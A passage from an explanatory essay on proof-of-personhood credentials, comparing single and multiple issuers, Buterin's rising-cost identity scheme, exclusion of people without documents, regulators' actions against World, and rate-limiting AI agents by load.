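The obvious obstacle is finding an issuer that everyone would accept. Porcelli recalls that "SybilGuard", a paper on an earlier defence against Sybil attacks, argues that it would be hard to establish a central authority that every user in the world trusts, and that asking for sensitive information would scare users away.

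### The argument for several issuers

Adler and colleagues reach their own answer by rejecting two extremes.

At one extreme, anyone can get as many credentials as they like. The issuer only has to check that the applicant is human, so it needs no records for catching duplicates, and losing a credential hardly matters. No issuer has much power over its members. But services can't limit anyone, because a banned member can get another credential.

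At the other extreme, the world has one issuer and each person gets one credential. Deception at scale becomes harder, but someone who objects to the issuer's methods has to accept them or go without a credential. Losing a credential is also more serious, since no other issuer can supply a substitute. The issuer may need to keep more data about its members to know which credential to cancel when it replaces one.

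Their case for something in between has four steps.

1. To reduce deception at scale, services must be able to limit what each person does.
2. The limit on credentials doesn't have to be one. A person with three is a much smaller problem than a person with 100.
3. A single issuer would have too much power over who can take part online.
4. If several issuers each give a person one credential, the total stays small and people have a choice.

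Adler and colleagues therefore want one credential per person from each issuer, and several issuers.

Letting each person hold a few credentials does little harm to product ratings, where a few extra reviews barely move the average, but it can change the result of a close vote. Suppose a poll of 10,000 people would end 5,050 to 4,950 if everyone voted once. If 100 people on the losing side each vote with three credentials, they add 200 votes and their side wins 5,150 to 5,050.

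Step 4 assumes that the number of issuers stays small, but the proposal doesn't fix that number. In practice, each service sets its own limit by choosing which issuers to accept. Adler and colleagues suggest looking for issuers whose members don't overlap. For example, two states that each enrol only their own residents would bring in many users and few duplicates.

The number of issuers and the number of credentials per person are also separate choices. A single worldwide issuer could give everyone three credentials, which would set the same limit as three issuers giving one each but leave people with no other issuer to use. Three issuers could also compare their records and limit each person to one credential in total. Adler and colleagues think this might work where the issuers all rely on the same identity card. They add that some people will have chosen one issuer to avoid another.

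### Buterin's objection to strict uniqueness

Vitalik Buterin's *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025) makes an objection that applies no matter who issues the credential. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, agrees that zero-knowledge proofs solve a lot of privacy problems, but he worries about what happens when services use them to give each person a single account.

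An ordinary person today can easily get about five Google accounts, and many people keep a second social network account that isn't under their own name. If every network allowed only one account per person, people would have to do everything on each network under one identity. A service could avoid this by using codes that change each session. Buterin expects most services to choose whatever is convenient and suits their business, which probably means one permanent code per user.

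The proofs also protect people only if they can keep their secret. A government could force someone to hand it over and then trace all their accounts, and an employer could make disclosure a condition of the job. Buterin notes that the United States had already begun requiring visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. Allowing everyone five identities wouldn't solve this, because an official who knows the number can demand all five.

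Buterin would let people get more than one identity, at a rising cost. He reasons from voting, where someone with ten times the resources can buy ten times as many votes. Each vote is also worth ten times as much to them, because they have ten times as much at stake, so they gain 100 times as much from voting. If N identities bring N² times the benefit of one, he argues, they should cost N² times as much. At a base price of $1, a second identity would cost $3, bringing the total to $4, and the hundredth would cost $199, bringing the total to $10,000.

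To charge these prices, somebody has to know how many identities a person already has. Otherwise Ana could buy 100 first identities at $1 each. Taken literally, the scheme needs a unique credential underneath, which Buterin wants to avoid relying on. He accepts that the ideal is hard to achieve and proposes to approximate it with many kinds of identity, none of them dominant. Most people have a few forms of identification, and each additional one takes more effort to get. IPTF's working example is Human Passport, which combines several weak signals into a score when communities hand out grants. IPTF also warns that weak signals such as email accounts are easy to forge at scale.

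Renting would undermine the rising price as well. Suppose Ana wants N identities and hires m people for h dollars each, and each of them gets N/m identities at a base price of a dollars. She pays

m × h + a × N²/m.

Under Buterin's rule, N identities cost one person N² times the base price, a. If a buyer instead pays m people h dollars each to get identities for her, the best choice of m lowers her total cost to 2N√(a × h), which rises in proportion to N. For 1,000 identities at a base price of $1, with lenders at $50, she would hire about 141 people to get seven identities each. That would cost her about $14,000, compared with $1 million on her own. Under a strict limit of one identity per person, she would need 1,000 lenders and $50,000. Buterin's rule makes pseudonyms affordable for ordinary people, but it also makes fake crowds cheaper than a strict limit would for anyone who can find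 lenders.

### A dissident who needs two accounts

Suppose a teacher called Leyla lives under a government that jails its critics. She has a social network account in her own name and wants a second, unlinked account where she can write about corruption. The network allows one account per credential.

If everyone has a single worldwide credential, a person with a public account on a network can't also open an anonymous one there. Her phone produces the same code the second time, and the network turns her away. She could close her public account and start again anonymously, but people would notice that she had gone.

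If there are several issuers, she can use a credential from another one, and the network receives an unrelated code. This works only if she qualifies with two issuers that the network accepts. If one of them is her own government, she may not want to depend on it, and Adler and colleagues point out that a hostile government could keep the other issuer's equipment out of the country. They also mention a simpler remedy, in which the network allows each credential three accounts that nobody can link.

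Under Buterin's scheme, someone who needs another identity pays a little more or finds another form of identification. The police also have no standard number of identities to demand.

None of these arrangements protects her fully if the police make her unlock her phone. In the simplest designs, they can use the secret on it to work out all her codes, and if the network publishes its members' codes, they can look hers up. Buterin suggests having the user and the service compute the code together, so that the police would need the service's help too, but a government can also pressure the service.

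Her writing might identify her even if the codes don't. Thirty-three yes-or-no facts can be enough to single out one person among eight billion, because each can halve the number of candidates. AI tools can infer such facts from her choice of words and when she posts. Buterin says he has published things anonymously by writing them in another language and translating them with a model on his own computer.

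A limit on posts instead of accounts would help Leyla more than an extra credential. The network could let people open as many accounts as they liked but use anonymous codes to hold each person to ten posts a day in total. Leyla could divide her ten posts between two accounts, and the codes wouldn't reveal that both accounts were hers. Votes could work the same way. The drawback is that the network could ban an account but not the person behind it.

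The table compares these rules for Leyla and for Ana, the seller who wants as many accounts as possible. It assumes that nobody rents credentials and that Ana has $10,000.

| Rule | Can Leyla have two accounts? | How many can Ana have? |
|---|---|---|
| One worldwide credential, one account each | No | 1 |
| One worldwide credential, three accounts each | Yes | 3 |
| Three issuers, one account per credential | If she qualifies with two of them | 3 |
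| Rising price from a base of $1 | Yes, for $4 in total | 100 |
| One worldwide credential, with a limit on posts | Yes | Any number, sharing ten posts a day |

Only the last rule gives Leyla a second account without giving Ana more influence. Its weakness, as Buterin points out, is that networks would have to choose it.

### Who would be left out

A credential that requires a state document excludes people who have none. The World Bank's *Global progress in identification* estimates that more than 800 million people, or one in ten, lack one, down from 850 million in 2021. More than half are children whose births nobody registered, who are unlikely to be running agents yet. Among adults, coverage is lowest in sub-Saharan Africa, where about 80% have identification and nine countries are below 70%. In twelve developing economies, women are less likely than men to have identification, and the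 difference reaches 20 percentage points in Niger.

Some people have identity documents but can't use them to prove anything online. The World Bank counts 2.9 billion people without access to a digital identity for online transactions. In the surveyed countries that offer one, only about 32% of adults said they had it. Phone numbers are a poor substitute, because 41% of adults without identification say they can't buy a SIM card.

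Accepting different kinds of evidence would reduce these gaps. A stateless person can have their eyes scanned, and someone with an eye injury may have a passport. If two issuers each couldn't serve 10% of people, and being excluded by one didn't make exclusion by the other more or less likely, only 1% would be unable to use either. The real figure would be higher, since someone in a remote village may have neither a passport nor an Orb nearby.

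People who have documents can also have them taken away. If Leyla used her passport to get her credential and her government cancels the passport, she may be unable to renew the credential when it expires. An issuer can protect her until then by recording that it has seen her passport but not which credential it gave her, so that it couldn't identify her credential even if the government asked. But if credentials last only a month, to make renting them harder, this protects her for at most a month. Short expiry dates therefore give more power to whoever controls the underlying document. A government that issues the credentials itself could also issue them to invented citizens to drown her out.

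A dominant private issuer could decide which services may use its credentials, much as the credit card networks have excluded some pornography sites. Its credentials could also become hard to refuse. Torpey reports that World's sales material for its Zoom check offers to put an Orb in a customer's office so that any employee can verify. An employee who doesn't want an eye scan may find it awkward to tell the boss.

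Buterin thinks the biggest danger is that one form of identity gains nearly 100% of the market, because services could then make it the only way to log in. He would prefer World and similar projects to supply the first members of networks in which people vouch for each other.

### What regulators decided about World

In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered World's companies to delete the biometric data they had collected in the country. According to Torpey, the court found that the companies had obtained consent by offering people WLD, World's cryptocurrency. In October 2025, the Philippines' privacy commission ordered the project to stop, holding that the tokens were an "undue influence" that made users' consent invalid.

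On 3 October 2025, Colombia's Superintendence of Industry and Commerce ordered the permanent closure of World's operations and the deletion of the biometric data under the country's personal data law, Law 1581 of 2012. OlarteMoure's *Sanction for collecting biometric data without consent* explains that the companies behind World had paid people for iris scans without informed consent or adequate protection. The companies appealed, but the authority upheld its decision on 18 June 2026, making it final, according to Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure of World Foundation*.

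On 13 February 2026, before any new scanning began, Spain's data protection agency warned Tools for Humanity, the company that runs World, that its plans for Barcelona could break European data protection law. PPC Land notes that this was a precautionary warning under Article 58.2(a) of the General Data Protection Regulation, not a fine or a finding that the company had broken the law. Three days later, the agency announced that the Spanish relaunch had been postponed, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026).

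World says its system protects privacy. The Spanish warning, AEPD (2026), quotes a letter the company sent three weeks earlier, in which it cited its "commitment to transparency" and its efforts to show that it complies with the law. In October, World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, said people understand that they don't have to give their photos to anyone at the company, and pointed to its open-source code. World also keeps the Orb's signed face image on the user's own phone.

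This is a reasonable answer to people who worry about a company collecting their pictures, but it doesn't address the finding in Kenya and the Philippines that people had agreed because World paid them. A worldwide issuer needs nearly everyone to enrol, so it has to give them a reason. If the reason is that they can't use ordinary websites without a credential, their consent is arguably no freer than if they had agreed in exchange for tokens.

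Deletion orders also conflict with the search for duplicates. Once an issuer deletes someone's iris code, it can't recognise that person if they enrol again abroad. To keep to one credential per person, it would have to cancel their first credential when it deletes the code.

The Colombian decision is also a practical argument against relying on one issuer. If services accepted only World's credential, people in Colombia who hadn't yet enrolled would have to travel abroad for a scan before they could join, because of an order meant to protect their privacy.

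### Limiting agents by the harm or load they cause

Two papers suggest that services shouldn't restrict agents according to who is behind them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. A platform could restrict agents only to deal with a concrete risk, and only by the least restrictive means that works. Server load, fraud and other people's privacy would be legitimate reasons, but protecting the platform's own agent from competitors would not. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) would give agents the same access rights as the people they represent. Websites would limit how fast agents can make requests instead of blocking all agents.

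A cap on how many agents a person can run does badly by this standard. A thousand agents that each make one request an hour put less load on a website than one agent that makes a request every second. A cap of twenty agents per person would block most of the thousand and allow the busy agent, while a limit on request rate would slow only the busy agent.

American courts have used load and damage to decide similar cases. Pattison and colleagues describe a 2000 ruling that stopped a company's software from searching eBay, where it generated about 1.5% of daily traffic. In 2003, California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's complaint about mass emails to its staff because the emails had not damaged or impaired its servers.

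Agents can put a serious load on websites. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate twenty times as much traffic as a human user. An overloaded website has to decide whose requests to slow down. Giving every agent an equal share of the capacity would favour whoever runs the most agents, so dividing it fairly between people requires some way of counting people.

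The objection is weakest for goods meant to go to each person once. A second vote in a poll is wrong only because the same person cast both votes. It puts almost no load on the server and looks just like the first. Scarce tickets, free trials and emergency aid raise the same problem, because someone who takes two shares leaves less for others even if each request is harmless by itself.

Charging for credentials doesn't stop rich people from buying many of them. The web forum Something Awful charged $10 for an account, and Twitter charged $8 a month for a checkmark. Buterin thinks $8 was too little to seriously limit abuse. A price high enough to stop a rich buyer would shut out poor people first. He also argues that 1,000 people with $100 each should have more say than one person with $100,000, because they are likely to know more between them.

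Under Pattison and colleagues' principles, an agent would have to respect any limit that applies to its user. If Ana has one vote, her fifty agents have one vote between them. But for services that people can use anonymously, the principles would let an agent show only that somebody had authorised it. That isn't enough for a poll, which also has to detect when the same person votes twice.

A town that wants to poll its residents can issue one credential to each person on its register, and it doesn't matter how many other credentials they have. A band selling concert tickets to fans around the world has no such register. It can either accept credentials from several issuers, which lets some fans buy more than their share, or accept only one issuer's and turn away fans who can't or won't enrol with it.
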